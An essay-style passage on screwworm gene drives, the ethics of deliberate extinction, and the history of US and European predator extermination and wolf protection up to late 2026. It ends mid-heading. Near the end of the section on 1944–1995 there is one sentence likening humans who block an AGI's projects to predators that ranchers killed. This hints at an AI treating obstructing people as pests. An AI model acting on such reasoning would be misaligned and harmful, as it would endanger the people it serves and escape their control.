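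By 10 August 2026 USDA had confirmed 45 screwworm cases in the United States. Gibbs (2026), in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest*, reported 116 on 6 November, more than half from the previous thirty days. By mid-November there were 139, in Texas, New Mexico and Arizona, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *New World screwworm spreading rapidly across Southwestern states* (2026). All three states were restricting the movement of animals. No person had caught the parasite in the United States, but Mexico and Central America had reported more than 2,850 human cases. On 29 November Davies (2026), in *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest*, reported that the fly was still spreading and that a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response.

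### From sterile flies to gene drives

The factories waste about half their effort on sterile females, which they release along with the males because they cannot separate the sexes on a large scale. Geneticists have bred screwworms whose female larvae die unless their food contains tetracycline, an antibiotic. A factory can add tetracycline to maintain its breeding stock and leave it out when raising flies for release, so that only males survive. In 2026 USDA announced its own male-only strain, called NovoFly, and expected it to double the supply of sterile flies.

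Scientists could also release such males without sterilising them. A male with two copies of the gene passes one to every offspring. His daughters die because wounds contain no tetracycline, and his sons survive with one copy each. The sons pass it to only half of their offspring, so the gene's effect halves with each generation and soon fades.

A *gene drive* prevents the fading. It is a piece of DNA that gets into nearly all of a carrier's offspring instead of the usual half. The most common design works like this:

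1. Scientists insert the drive at a chosen place on one of a fly's chromosomes. The drive contains the genes for an enzyme that cuts DNA and for a guide molecule that directs the enzyme to the same place on the partner chromosome.
2. In the cells that will become eggs or sperm, the enzyme cuts the partner chromosome.
3. The cell repairs the cut by copying the matching stretch of the undamaged chromosome, and copies the drive along with it.
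4. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so almost every egg or sperm carries it too.

If each fly leaves two surviving offspring, an ordinary gene that one fly carries in a single copy will pass, on average, to one of its offspring, one grandchild and one great-grandchild. With a gene drive, both offspring inherit it, then four grandchildren and eight great-grandchildren, and after ten generations more than a thousand flies carry it.

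The drive spreads through a whole population just as quickly. Suppose scientists release enough flies with two copies of it to make up a tenth of a population. If the flies mate at random and the drive copies itself perfectly, the share of chromosomes without it starts at 90 per cent and is squared in every generation. It falls to 81 per cent, then 66, 43, 19 and 3, and in the sixth generation after the release it is about a tenth of one per cent. An ordinary gene that neither helped nor harmed the flies would still be on 10 per cent of chromosomes.

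Scientists can use a gene drive to crash a population by placing it inside a gene that females need to breed. A female with one damaged copy is still fertile, so the drive at first spreads without much effect on the size of the population. Once it is common, most females inherit it from both parents and are sterile. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London released such a drive among caged malaria mosquitoes, and the mosquitoes died out within eleven generations.

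Resistance to a gene drive is more likely to appear in the wild than in a cage, because wild populations are larger and more varied. When the drive's enzyme cuts the DNA, the cell sometimes repairs it imperfectly and changes the sequence that the enzyme recognises. If the altered gene still works, the flies that have it are immune to the drive and will replace the others. The Imperial College team reduced this risk by choosing a stretch of DNA that hardly varies between mosquitoes, presumably because most changes to it are fatal or make females sterile.

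Field work has gone much more slowly than laboratory work. Target Malaria, a research group that hopes to use gene drives against African mosquitoes, released several thousand genetically modified sterile males without a drive in a village in Burkina Faso in 2019. The group later released another modified strain, also without a drive, but the government stopped the project in August 2025. In August 2026, the Congressional Research Service described gene drives against the screwworm as still experimental and in need of further regulatory approval.

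### Whether to end a species on purpose

Releasing sterile males suits keeping the screwworm behind a barrier or clearing it from an island, but would probably cost too much across South America. A gene drive could spread through the fly's population there, so people now have to decide whether they want the species to exist at all.

In 2024, Gregory Kaebnick of the Hastings Center, a bioethics institute in New York State, brought together ethicists, conservation biologists and other scientists to discuss this. One of them, Maxwell Scott, develops modified screwworms. *Deliberate extinction by genome modification* (Kaebnick, Collins and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reports that most of the group favoured full extinction for the screwworm.

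Their main reason is the suffering the fly causes. Its larvae eat animals alive, and people killed by the infection have died slowly and in pain. The fly also threatens the food supply in poorer countries. The group suspects that people in rich countries would long ago have tried to suppress any flesh-eating insect that sometimes killed them. The fly's return since 2023 suggests that keeping it out of one region may never be a permanent solution.

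Two objections to eradicating the screwworm are that the species may have value in itself, and that it may do some good by limiting the number of deer or feeding other animals. Kaebnick and colleagues take the first objection seriously but note that philosophers disagree about whether species have that kind of value. They find little evidence for the second. Mao overlooked the good that sparrows did, and China had no trial period without them before it set out to kill them all. There is better evidence about the screwworm, because North America went without it for decades and nobody has shown that this did the environment substantial harm.

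Kaebnick and colleagues are more cautious about mosquitoes, even though malaria kills more than half a million people a year. Only the malaria parasite has to disappear, and bed nets, vaccines, better health care or a gene drive that makes mosquitoes unable to carry it might achieve that. They also oppose using gene drives against rats and mice on islands if there is more than a negligible risk that the drive would escape and wipe out the whole species, although those rodents are pushing island birds towards extinction.

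The Hastings Center's *The Existential Possibilities for Genome Modification of Species* adds that "mere economic interest would not suffice" to justify an extinction. By that standard, nobody could have justified exterminating the thylacine, since graziers complained only about losing sheep. In another essay, Kaebnick writes that "hard cases should remain hard" and wants each case considered separately, so that one decision does not become a precedent for others.

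It is also unclear who should decide. A gene drive released in Uruguay would spread into Brazil. Kaebnick and colleagues would give most weight to local people, with a primary role for Indigenous peoples, when the aim is to remove an invasive animal from one place. But people far away also claim a stake in whether a species exists. The group recognises that rich countries made such choices about their own land for centuries and could now prevent poorer ones from doing the same, but it offers no set way to settle this.

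### Why people object to ending the wolf

Few people objected when sterile males released from aircraft eliminated the screwworm from North America, but any proposal to exterminate wolves there today would meet furious opposition. Part of the difference is the method. A female screwworm that mates with a sterile male does not detectably suffer, and no eagle or dog dies from eating her. The strychnine used on wolves was cruel and killed whatever took the bait. Gene drives let us consider extermination apart from the method. If a drive could eliminate wolves painlessly and affect nothing else directly, most people who object to poisoning them would presumably still object.

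Kaebnick and colleagues suspect that people rank species. Medieval Europeans arranged living things in a great chain of being, with humans above the other animals and insects near the bottom. Most Western scholars now reject the idea, but people may still follow it without noticing. Wolves look like dogs and raise their young in families, and people easily believe that a wolf feels pain, while few feel anything for a maggot.

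Another explanation is that the screwworm cannot live without doing harm. Its larvae have to eat a living animal, so people cannot keep wild screwworms and also prevent the injury. A wolf, by contrast, can live on deer, and a shepherd can protect his flock with dogs and fences. This explanation also fits the other cases. The malaria parasite has to infect people to complete its life cycle, and hardly anyone defends it. Few people defend the Guinea worm, which health workers have almost eradicated. It grows up to a metre long inside a person before it comes out through the skin. Mosquitoes, however, can live without carrying malaria, and rats can live without eating seabird chicks.

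The mosquito helps to distinguish these explanations. Mosquitoes are flies too, and nobody ranks them above screwworms, but they do far more harm. If Kaebnick and colleagues had judged by rank or harm alone, they should have been at least as willing to eradicate the mosquito. They were less willing because they saw another way to stop the disease.

How people rank species still seems to matter somewhat. When biologists took the last wild California condors into captivity in the 1980s, they treated the birds for lice and apparently wiped out a species of louse that lived only on condors. Lice seldom do much harm to a healthy bird, and the biologists could probably have kept some alive, but nobody seems to have thought of it.

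For most of history, being able to live without sheep did not protect wolves. Even farmers who knew that wolves could eat deer instead tried to kill every wolf, and Yellowstone's rangers killed wolves for eating elk. Frontier farmers at the Cape treated the San in much the same way, although the San had lived on game until the farmers shot it.

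## Why governments stopped trying to exterminate predators, 1944 to 1995

In 1939 the National Park Service sent the biologist Adolph Murie to Mount McKinley National Park (now Denali) in Alaska to study how wolves affected the park's wild Dall sheep. Hunters' groups had been pressing the Service to shoot the wolves. Murie worked there until August 1941. He watched a den where five adult wolves fed and guarded one litter, and he examined 1,174 droppings to learn what wolves ate.

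Murie also gathered the remains of 829 sheep, mostly skulls. Rings on a Dall sheep's horns show its age, so he could tell how old each was when it died. Very few had died between the ages of two and eight, and most of those had been badly diseased. The rest were mainly old sheep and lambs in their first year. He concluded in the National Park Service's *The Wolves of Mount McKinley* (1944) that wolves took mostly weak animals, many of which would soon have died anyway.

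Hunters who wanted more sheep to shoot could still gain by killing wolves, because Murie also found that wolves were the main check on the number of sheep. He added that a policy suited to a national park might not suit land used for other purposes. After the war, the Park Service killed some wolves at McKinley to placate hunters.

### Leopold and the Kaibab deer

Aldo Leopold had once campaigned to rid New Mexico of its last predators, but by then he was a professor of wildlife management in Wisconsin. His essay "Thinking Like a Mountain" came out in 1949, a year after his death. In it he describes shooting at a wolf and her grown pups as a young forester, because he thought fewer wolves meant more deer. Later he saw mountains that deer had stripped of every young tree. He came to suspect that as deer fear wolves, "so does a mountain live in mortal fear of its deer". Nautilus' *What the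 Deer Are Telling Us* credits the essay with the first outline of what ecologists call a *trophic cascade*, in which predators protect plants by limiting the animals that eat them.

Leopold's best-known example was the Kaibab Plateau, on the north rim of the Grand Canyon. In 1906 President Theodore Roosevelt made it a game preserve, which ended deer hunting, and government hunters then killed hundreds of mountain lions and thousands of coyotes. In Leopold's account, the deer herd grew from 4,000 to 100,000 by 1924, and 60 per cent of them starved in the next two winters.

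In 1970 the ecologist Graeme Caughley pointed out that 100,000 was only the highest of several guesses. The forest supervisor had made the only continuous series of estimates. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, the supervisor put the herd at about 30,000 in 1923 and in every year from 1924 to 1929, when it was supposedly collapsing. Ranchers had also been taking sheep and cattle off the plateau, which left more food for the deer. The story later disappeared from textbooks.

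Binkley, Moore and colleagues (2006), in *Was Aldo Leopold right about the Kaibab Deer herd?*, tested whether the plateau had too many deer in the 1920s without relying on deer counts. Aspen shoots are most of what the deer eat in summer, so a very large herd should have left few young trees to grow up. The researchers worked out the ages of the plateau's aspens and found only about a tenth as many from the 1920s as expected. Few dated from 1953 to 1962 either, after a second surge in deer. So there were almost certainly too many deer in the 1920s. Tree ages cannot show whether the cause was the loss of predators or the removal of livestock, but the researchers think predators can keep a small herd from growing.

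Even if Leopold was entirely right, his argument appealed more to foresters and hunters than to ranchers, because a sheep owner gains little from healthy aspens on a distant mountain.

### Two committees and a ban on poison

Sheep ranchers wanted more predators killed after the war. In 1947 government hunters began using Compound 1080, a poison so strong that 1.6 grams would make a hundred pounds of horsemeat lethal to coyotes. *American Wildlife Policy and Environmental Ideology* (Dunlap 1986) reports that officials meant to use it only where other methods had failed. But by 1950 they had 16,668 bait stations, which by their own estimate covered 91 per cent of Idaho and 83 per cent of Utah. One rancher boasted of raising 7,000 lambs on open range without herders or fences and without losing any to predators, so killing coyotes saved him the herders' wages as well as the lambs.

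In 1963 the Secretary of the Interior, Stewart Udall, asked five wildlife specialists to review the federal predator control programme. Aldo Leopold's son Starker chaired the committee, and two other members had once held senior posts in the agency they were reviewing. The committee concluded in 1964 that the killing was "considerably in excess of the amount that can be justified" (quoted in Feldman, 2007, *Public opinion, the Leopold Report, and the reform of federal predator control*). It found little evidence that poisoning protected livestock, but it accepted that ranchers sometimes needed help and thought the poison 1080 could be safe and humane if hunters used it properly. It warned that the public would force a more drastic change if the agency did not reform itself.

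The agency replaced most of its state supervisors, cut its use of 1080 stations by 21 per cent and changed its name to the Division of Wildlife Services. It also told staff to write "toxicant" instead of "poison" and "removal" instead of "kill", much as an earlier chief had told staff to avoid "extermination".

The public was not satisfied. In 1969 forty million people watched a television documentary about men hunting wolves from aircraft in Alaska, and more than 1,600 wrote to the agency to protest. In 1971 hikers near Casper, Wyoming, found the first of about two dozen dead eagles, and the Senate held hearings. Dunlap thinks the eagles mattered more at those hearings than the coyotes did.

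A second committee, led by the biologist Stanley Cain, reported the next winter. The Department of the Interior's *Interior, CEQ Release Advisory Committee Study Report on Predator Control* (1972) summarises its findings. The committee found little reliable information on how much livestock predators killed, and concluded that the government had spread poison over millions of acres "on a largely speculative basis". It wanted hunters to stop using poison and target only the individual animals that threatened livestock. It also wanted ranchers' associations to stop paying for the programme, and suggested that the government consider insuring ranchers against losses.

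On 8 February 1972 President Richard Nixon banned the use of poison against predators on most federal land and in federal programmes. He said Americans no longer accepted that "the only good predator is a dead one". The Environmental Law Reporter's *Executive Orders on Pesticides, Off-Road Vehicles in this Month's Issues* (1973) explains that an agency could make an exception in an emergency to protect human health, an endangered species or a nationally important natural resource. Agencies could not make an exception to save sheep. A month later the new Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned interstate sales of the poisons, which affected private land too.

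Government hunters kept killing coyotes by other means. The Department of the Interior's *Predator Control on Federal Lands Continuing Without Use of Poisons* (1972) assured ranchers that hunters were still trapping and shooting coyotes and killing pups in their dens. In the mid-1990s federal hunters killed more than 70,000 coyotes a year, within the range of 60,000 to 100,000 that Dunlap gives for the years before the ban.

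#### How far the ban was relaxed

Ranchers began to regain use of the poison within two years. From late 1973 the EPA issued permits for "experimental" use of the M-44, a spring-loaded tube set in the ground that shoots cyanide into the mouth of an animal that tugs at its scented top. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Coyote Control* (1975) objected that officials had already tested the device thoroughly, and that one permit allowed the Department of the Interior 100,000 cyanide capsules. Between June and October 1974 the department reported killing 573 coyotes with M-44s, along with 119 foxes, 14 opossums, ten raccoons, ten skunks, six feral dogs and a calf.

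In July 1975 President Gerald Ford allowed a year of experiments with cyanide on federal land, and in 1976 he let agencies use it there routinely. In January 1982 Reagan's *Executive Order 12342* (1982) revoked what was left of Nixon's order. In 1985 the EPA approved 1080 again, but only in a collar worn by sheep. The collar poisons a coyote that bites it, so it kills only coyotes that attack sheep, as both committees had wanted. Ranchers never regained the old system of scattering poisoned carcasses across the West.

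### Laws to protect species

The Endangered Species Act of 1973 was harder to undo. The House passed the final version by 355 votes to 4. The Act made it illegal to hunt, trap, harass or kill an animal listed as endangered, on private land as well as public. It also forbade federal agencies to put a listed species at risk of extinction. A rancher could no longer legally shoot a listed wolf to save a calf. Congress left out insect pests that posed "an overwhelming and overriding risk to man", so the government would not have to protect the screwworm.

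The government had listed the wolf as endangered by 1974, as Mastroni notes. Farmers in northern Minnesota were almost the only ones who still had to live with wolves. In 1978 the government moved the wolves there to a less protected category, which allowed its trappers to kill wolves that had attacked livestock.

European governments agreed the Bern Convention in 1979, and it came into force in 1982. Members must prohibit the deliberate killing of strictly protected animals, which included brown bears and, until 2025, wolves. They may make exceptions to prevent serious damage to livestock if there is no other satisfactory solution and the killing will not endanger the population. Governments could opt out for particular species when they joined. Spain, which had more wolves than any other country in western Europe, opted out for the wolf. *Perspectives on wolves after their recolonization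 in Flanders, Belgium* credits the convention and the European Union's Habitats Directive of 1992 with helping wolves spread back across Europe.

### The return to Yellowstone

In January 1995 federal biologists brought 14 wolves from Alberta to Yellowstone, where rangers had killed the last breeding packs in the 1920s. They kept the wolves in pens for about ten weeks so they would not run straight home, then released them in March. Another 17 came from British Columbia the following year.

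The government had made the plan cheap for ranchers. Its biologists predicted that about 100 wolves would kill some 19 cattle and 68 sheep a year around the park, worth perhaps $20,000. Ranchers could legally shoot a wolf they caught attacking livestock on their own land, because the Act has looser rules for reintroduced animals. Defenders of Wildlife, a conservation group, paid ranchers for confirmed losses.

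#### Did wolves change the park's plants?

Yellowstone soon replaced the Kaibab as the standard example of a trophic cascade. Biologists counted about 19,000 elk in the park's northern herd in the mid-1990s and fewer than 4,000 in 2013. Elk eat young willows and aspens, and William Ripple and Robert Beschta of Oregon State University found both growing taller in many places. They argued that wolves had caused this by killing elk and making the rest wary. But bears and mountain lions also became more common, and people shot many of the elk that left the park in winter.

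A long experiment, published by Thompson Hobbs and colleagues in 2024, suggests that having fewer elk was not enough to restore the willows. From 2001, the researchers fenced elk out of some plots beside small streams, dammed the water in others as beavers would, did both in some, and did neither in the rest. After twenty years, the willows were tall in plots with both a fence and a dam, but mostly short in plots with neither. Beavers had left these streams after elk ate the willows they depended on. Without dams, the streams had cut deeper and left the willow roots too dry, and returning the wolves did not reverse this.

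In 2025 Ripple and colleagues reported that the volume of willow crowns at 25 streamside sites had grown by about 1,500 per cent between 2001 and 2020, one of the strongest trophic cascades on record. Daniel MacNulty of Utah State University and colleagues replied the same year that the analysis was circular, because Ripple's team had calculated volume from the willows' height and then used the same relationship to predict volume from height. They also objected that the team had compared different sets of plots in different years. They thought willows had grown modestly, and much more in some places than in others.

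MacNulty's group is probably right about the willows. The evidence for aspens is better. Another Oregon State team reported in 2025 that a third of the 87 stands it surveyed had many tall saplings, whereas surveys in the 1990s had found none. It is still hard to separate the wolves' contribution from that of bears, mountain lions and human hunters.

### What changed people's minds

The dispute about willows cannot explain why the government brought wolves back, because nearly all the evidence for a cascade dates from after their release. Earlier research did weaken the case for killing predators, but both committees mainly said that nobody had shown the poisoning to be worth its cost, which is different from showing that coyotes are useful. Dunlap finds that the government had little more evidence in 1972 than in 1964, but the politics had changed. Nixon wanted environmentalists' votes and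 expected to keep the ranchers', and his new environmental council could send him proposals without going through Congress, where western members had protected the programme. If the usefulness of predators had been decisive, we would also expect sheep ranchers to have changed their minds, and they did not.

Sympathy for predators grew. *Never Cry Wolf*, Farley Mowat's popular 1963 book about a wolf family, sold a million copies. In 2014, George, Slagle and colleagues repeated a 1978 survey of attitudes to 26 kinds of animal, with 1,287 people (*Changes in attitudes toward animals in the United States*, 2016). The share who felt positively about wolves had risen by 42 per cent, and about coyotes by 47 per cent. A rise from 40 per cent of people to 57 per cent, for example, would be an increase of about 42 per cent. Attitudes to most of the other animals hardly changed. But the first survey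 took place five years after Congress passed the Endangered Species Act, so comparing the two cannot show whether sympathy led to the law or whether the law and the absence of wolves made sympathy easier.

People were also less likely to lose livestock to predators. The number of American sheep ranchers fell from about 200,000 in 1950 to 59,700 in 1972, according to Feldman, and by 1970 fewer than 5 per cent of Americans lived on farms, so most voters could protect coyotes without losing any animals of their own. Wealth alone doesn't explain the change, since India banned tiger hunting in the early 1970s, when most Indians were poor. There too, the people who made the decision were not the villagers whose cattle the tigers ate.

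Surveys of people who live near wolves generally support this. *Rule-based habitat suitability modelling for the reintroduction of the grey wolf* cites 1997 research in which 36 per cent of Scots favoured bringing wolves back, but only 17 per cent of people in Glen Affric, one of the proposed sites, did. *The Return of Large Carnivores and Extensive Farming Systems*, a review of European research, found strongly negative attitudes among hunters and rural people, and cites studies in which people were more tolerant where there were no wolves or bears. But *Europeans support large carnivore recovery*, a 2025 survey of 10,000 people, found little difference between town and country, perhaps because most people in the countryside do not keep sheep either.

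The best evidence would come from asking the same people before and after wolves arrive. *Living with wolves*, a worldwide review, found that few studies recorded when the wolves had returned, and that studies of changes over time had conflicting results. In Wisconsin, Adrian Treves and colleagues surveyed the same residents in 2001 and 2009, while the wolf population was growing, and found that they had become less tolerant of wolves.

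That leaves the explanation that people lost little by protecting wolves because the wolves had already gone. The laws fit this closely. They gave the strongest protection to the wolf, which had disappeared from almost all ranching country, and none to the coyote, which still killed lambs everywhere in the West. Minnesota and Spain still had wolves, and both kept more freedom to kill them. Alaska had thousands, which the Act did not protect, and in the 1970s the state began shooting wolves from aircraft so that hunters would have more moose and caribou. Americans in 1973 presumably felt much the same about a wolf in Alaska as about one in Wyoming, but people had far more to lose by protecting Alaska's.

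The absence of predators can't be the whole explanation, because people who cared only about cost would have left Yellowstone without wolves. The government spent money to restore an animal it had once paid men to kill, despite ranchers' objections. It did so because people sympathized with wolves, and the cost was low and fell mostly on others. The restoration was possible only because wolves had survived in Canada, whereas the thylacine was already beyond help when Tasmania protected it.

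This history only partly supports the hope that people stop exterminating animals once they know more and need less. Most Americans came to know more and need less, and they outvoted those who still wanted the old campaign. Ranchers had access to the same research and still asked for poison, but many were working on thin margins, so we do not know what they would have done if they could easily have afforded the losses. Attitudes changed mainly among people who did not have predators in their way. An AGI whose projects people were blocking would be in the ranchers' position, unless it was so rich that the delay hardly mattered to it.

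## Recovered predators and the return of culling, 1995 to 2026

Wolves have returned to many farming districts that once got rid of them, so people there again have something to lose by protecting them. Most governments have responded by letting people kill some wolves but not wipe out the species. Farmers in several countries are pressing for the right to kill more.

### Wolf numbers and livestock losses

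*Continuing recovery of wolves in Europe* (Di Bernardi, Chapron and colleagues, 2025) reports that at least 21,500 wolves lived in Europe in 2022, about 19,000 of them in the European Union. It draws on monitoring reports and expert estimates from 34 countries, and puts the growth over a decade at 58 per cent. Germany had one pack in 2000 and 184 in 2022. Wolves have reached every country on the European mainland except Monaco, San Marino and the Vatican.

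The Wolf Conservation Center, an advocacy group, estimates that the United States outside Alaska has about 7,600 grey wolves, according to CP24's *Trump again seeks to remove protections for wolves* (2026). Perhaps a quarter of a million wolves lived in the country before Europeans arrived. More than half of the 7,600 live near the Great Lakes, with nearly 2,500 in Minnesota, more than 1,200 in Wisconsin and more than 750 in Michigan. Government biologists counted 317 Mexican wolves, a small south-western subspecies, at the end of 2025.

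Wolves kill about 56,000 domestic animals a year in the European Union, two-thirds of them sheep and goats. That is about three per wolf and 0.02 per cent of the EU's 279 million head of livestock.

The American figures are less precise. Humane World for Animals' *Trump’s executive order sacrifices wolves to shore up rancher and farmer support* cites government data showing that all wild carnivores together kill fewer than 1 per cent of cows and sheep. Defenders of Wildlife says wolves cause less than 1 per cent of all livestock losses. Far more animals die of illness and bad weather. Both groups campaign for wolves, but nobody seriously disputes that wolves kill a small share of the national herd. In Montana, officials confirm roughly a hundred wolf kills of cattle and sheep in a typical year, out of about 2.5 million animals.

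### Why the average misleads

A farmer bears the losses on his own ranch, even when they are a tiny share of the continent's livestock. If wolves kill 25 calves across a hundred ranches with 250 calves each, the overall loss is 0.1 per cent. But if all 25 die on two ranches, those two lose 5 per cent of their calves and the other 98 lose none.

Real losses are similarly concentrated. In 2025 a single pack in California's Sierra Valley killed or injured 70 cattle between late March and early September, about 63 per cent of the state's livestock losses to wolves in that period. State officials spent months trying to drive the wolves off with patrols and drones, then killed four of them in October.

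Ranchers also lose money on the calves that survive. In 2014 Joseph Ramler and colleagues published a study of calf weights on 18 ranches in western Montana over about 15 years. Calves weighed no detectably less when a wolf pack's territory overlapped the ranch. But where officials had confirmed that wolves killed cattle, the calves sold that year were 22 pounds lighter on average, perhaps because nervous cows graze less. An average ranch sold 264 calves, so it lost $6,679, more than the price of several calves. At $4 a pound, roughly the price of light calves in late 2025, the same shortfall would cost about $23,000.

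In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Davis, estimated that one wolf can cost ranchers between $69,000 and $162,000, mainly because calves weigh less and fewer cows conceive. The lower figure assumes that wolves affect the herds moderately, and the higher one that they affect them severely. Seventy-two per cent of the wolf droppings the researchers tested contained cattle DNA, and cattle living near wolves had more of the stress hormone cortisol in their hair. The estimate comes from only three packs in a region with few elk, so it is probably too high for wolves that live mainly on deer. Vernon Bailey's 1907 estimate of $1,000 a year per wolf, about $35,000 in today's money, was probably too high as well.

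People don't always object to predators in proportion to what they lose. Di Bernardi and colleagues note that horse owners in north-western Spain tolerate frequent wolf attacks because they consider them normal. In Sweden, wolves kill about ten hunting dogs a year, and these deaths cause a bitter national argument.

### Whether killing wolves protects livestock

In 2014 Robert Wielgus and Kaylie Peebles of Washington State University reported that killing wolves increased livestock losses. They compared the number of wolves killed each year in Idaho, Montana and Wyoming from 1987 to 2012 with livestock losses the following year. Each additional wolf killed was associated with about 4 per cent more sheep and 5 to 6 per cent more cattle lost the next year. Losses fell only when people killed more than a quarter of the wolves in a year. They suggested that killing a breeding wolf could break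 up its pack and leave several breeding pairs in place of one.

However, wolf numbers, livestock losses and culls had all risen together over those 25 years, and the original model did not properly account for the trend. When Neelam Poudyal and colleagues reanalysed the same data in 2016 with a term for time, the result reversed. Each wolf killed was associated with 1.9 per cent fewer cattle and 3.4 per cent fewer sheep lost the next year. Because the two teams reached opposite conclusions from the same state totals, I would not rely much on either. The totals also cannot show whether the wolves people killed were the ones attacking livestock.

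In 2015, Elizabeth Bradley and colleagues instead analyzed what individual packs did after 967 attacks on livestock in the same three states. When officials killed no wolves, the typical pack attacked again within 19 days. When they killed part of the pack, the gap was 64 days, and when they killed the whole pack, about two years passed before wolves attacked there again. Officials chose which packs to remove, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but that would not easily explain a difference between 19 days and two years. Killing a whole pack worked only until other wolves moved in.

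Public hunting does much less. In 2025 Leandra Merz and colleagues compared parts of the north-western United States where states had opened wolf hunting with parts where they had not, using records from 2005 to 2021. Each wolf that hunters killed saved about 0.07 of a farm animal, or one animal for about every 14 wolves. This is about what we should expect. Montana has about one confirmed kill of a farm animal a year for every ten wolves, so removing a wolf at random should prevent about a tenth of a kill a year.

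No experiment has settled the question. Di Bernardi and colleagues point out that researchers would have to choose at random which packs to kill and which to leave, and that they have not done so.

#### Seventy-one wolves and sixty-one farm animals

The most quoted figures on American wolf control come from a National Public Radio investigation, *'That's a bloodbath'* (Eisner and McMillan, 2024). The reporters obtained thousands of work orders from Wildlife Services, the federal programme descended from the Biological Survey's hunters. From June 2019 to June 2022, its employees killed 71 wolves at five locations in Montana, where wolves harmed 61 cattle and sheep in the same period. The reporters concluded that the government killed 6 per cent of the state's wolves because of attacks on 0.002 per cent of its livestock.

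The arithmetic is right, but the comparison is lopsided. Seventy-one wolves is 6 per cent of the 1,100 alive at any one time, but spread over three years it is about 2 per cent a year, which wolves replace easily. The other percentage divides losses at five places by all the cattle and sheep in Montana. A rancher cares about the share of his own herd that is lost, which the figures do not show.

The raw counts are more informative, and they show that federal hunters killed more than one wolf for every farm animal that wolves were known to have harmed. Ranchers can fairly reply that wolves would have harmed more animals if the hunters had spared them, and that many carcasses are never found. A study of cattle on rough forest land in Idaho estimated that herders found only one in eight of the calves that wolves killed there. But the hunters killed 71 wolves at five sites, or about 14 at each.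 That is roughly two packs per site, so new wolves were probably replacing the dead ones.

Eisner and McMillan also found that the programme's employees had killed about 11,000 wild animals, mostly coyotes, on Montana properties with no recorded harm to livestock, only a "threat". They killed 318 coyotes at one location. Carter Niemeyer, who worked for the programme for 26 years, said hunters would shoot a wolf or coyote because it might kill a calf the next spring. Ranchers pay no fee when a hunter comes to their property, so they have the same reason to request a hunter as they did in the 1920s.

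Wildlife Services replied that it mostly deals with wildlife without killing it. Nearly three-quarters of the 1.45 million animals it killed in fiscal year 2023 were invasive species such as feral pigs and starlings.

### Dogs, fences and payments

Many farmers can protect their animals without killing wolves. MPR News' *Trump plan would allow gray wolves to be killed by ranchers* (2026) reports that Jonathan Miller, a farmer in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, lost a newborn calf to a wolf more than 20 years ago and kept losing livestock until he put up electric fencing.

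On open range, where fencing everything would cost too much, herders use large guard dogs, people who stay with the flock at night, and ropes hung with strips of cloth that wolves are reluctant to cross. In one part of Idaho, sheep owners and conservationists combined these methods for seven years. Between 10,000 and 22,000 sheep passed through each summer, and wolves killed 0.02 per cent of them. In a neighbouring area without the project, the rate was three and a half times as high, and officials killed wolves there. This was not a randomised comparison, but Di Bernardi and colleagues report a similar pattern across Europe, where losses usually rise when wolves arrive and fall once farmers protect their animals.

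Protecting livestock without killing predators works less well for cattle spread over thousands of acres. Andrew Bardwell, who manages a ranch near Augusta, Montana, told NPR he had tried it without success. Hilary Zaranek, from another Montana ranching family, thinks Wildlife Services never gave it a proper chance. Over five years Congress allotted less than 2 per cent of Wildlife Services' wildlife management budget to non-lethal protection.

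European countries pay about €17 million a year in compensation for livestock killed by predators, or around €300 per animal. American ranchers can now recover up to the full value of a confirmed kill from the federal government. The cattle industry still complains, in RFD-TV's *NCBA*, that owners often get little or nothing. The complaint is partly justified, because a rancher has to find the carcass before scavengers do, and payments for dead calves don't cover the weight that surviving calves fail to gain.

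Sweden took a different approach to the wolverine, a large relative of the weasel that eats reindeer. Since 1996 it has paid Sami herding communities for every wolverine litter that officials find on their land, however many reindeer the wolverines kill. A litter is worth about 200,000 kronor, roughly $20,000, so a herder who finds a den loses money if the mother dies. The wolverine population more than doubled in about ten years, largely because fewer people illegally killed breeding females.

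### Europe lowers the wolf's protection

In September 2022 a wolf killed Dolly, a pony belonging to Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. A year later the Commission said that concentrations of wolves had become a danger to livestock and potentially to people. Wolf attacks on people are extremely rare in Europe, and Di Bernardi and colleagues note that dogs were probably responsible for some of the reported ones.

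In December 2024 the members of the Bern Convention voted to move the wolf from the strictly protected list to the protected one, and the vote took effect in March 2025. The European Parliament and the member states then amended the Habitats Directive to match, and the amendment came into force in July 2025. Governments no longer have to show that they have tried everything else before allowing people to shoot a wolf. They can set hunting quotas or keep strict protection.

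EU member states must still keep the wolf at what the directive calls *favourable conservation status*, which means a population that is maintaining itself and has enough habitat to survive in the long term. They must report on it every six years. In July 2024 the European Court of Justice enforced this requirement, ruling that Castile and León, in Spain, could not allow wolf hunting while the species' status in Spain was unfavourable, even though the directive had always permitted hunting north of the River Duero. The Large Carnivore Initiative for Europe, a group of specialists, called the 2025 change premature. It worries, among other things, that many countries do not count their wolves well enough for a population that is hunted.

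### The American order of September 2026

On 4 September 2026 President Donald Trump signed an order that the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents as support for ranchers. He gave the Interior Secretary, Doug Burgum, 90 days to determine whether grey wolves and Mexican wolves had met the criteria for removal from the endangered species list or for a less protected category. If they had, Burgum's department was to begin the process and encourage states to loosen their rules on killing wolves.

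Trump seemed to think that ranchers could start shooting that day. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins had to explain that Burgum must act first, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump moves to allow ranchers and hunters to kill gray wolves* (2026). Burgum had still not decided on 20 November, according to George-Griffin's *Gray wolves could soon be removed from endangered species list* (2026). The 90 days ran out on 3 December.

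A finding that wolves have recovered would not by itself remove their protection. That takes either an act of Congress or a formal rule, which the Fish and Wildlife Service has to propose and open to public comment, according to Colorado Public Radio's *No national recovery plan for gray wolves* (2025). In early December 2026, a Michigan farmer who shot a wolf among his calves would still have been committing a federal crime. Miller says his neighbours shoot wolves anyway, "in the back way".

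In most of Idaho, Montana and Wyoming's ranching country the order changes nothing, because wolves there lost federal protection years ago.

In 2020, during Trump's first term, the US government had already taken grey wolves off the endangered species list nearly everywhere. Joe Biden's administration defended the decision, but a federal judge overturned it in 2022. An appeals court scheduled arguments in three wolf cases, including that one, for 13 October 2026 (Center for Biological Diversity's *9th Circuit to Hear Wolf Protections Arguments* (2026), a notice from one of the parties).

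Congress may act first. In December 2025 the House passed the *Pet and Livestock Protection Act*, which would require the Interior Secretary to reissue the 2020 rule within 60 days. The Senate had not voted on it when Trump signed his order.

#### How ranchers and scientists responded

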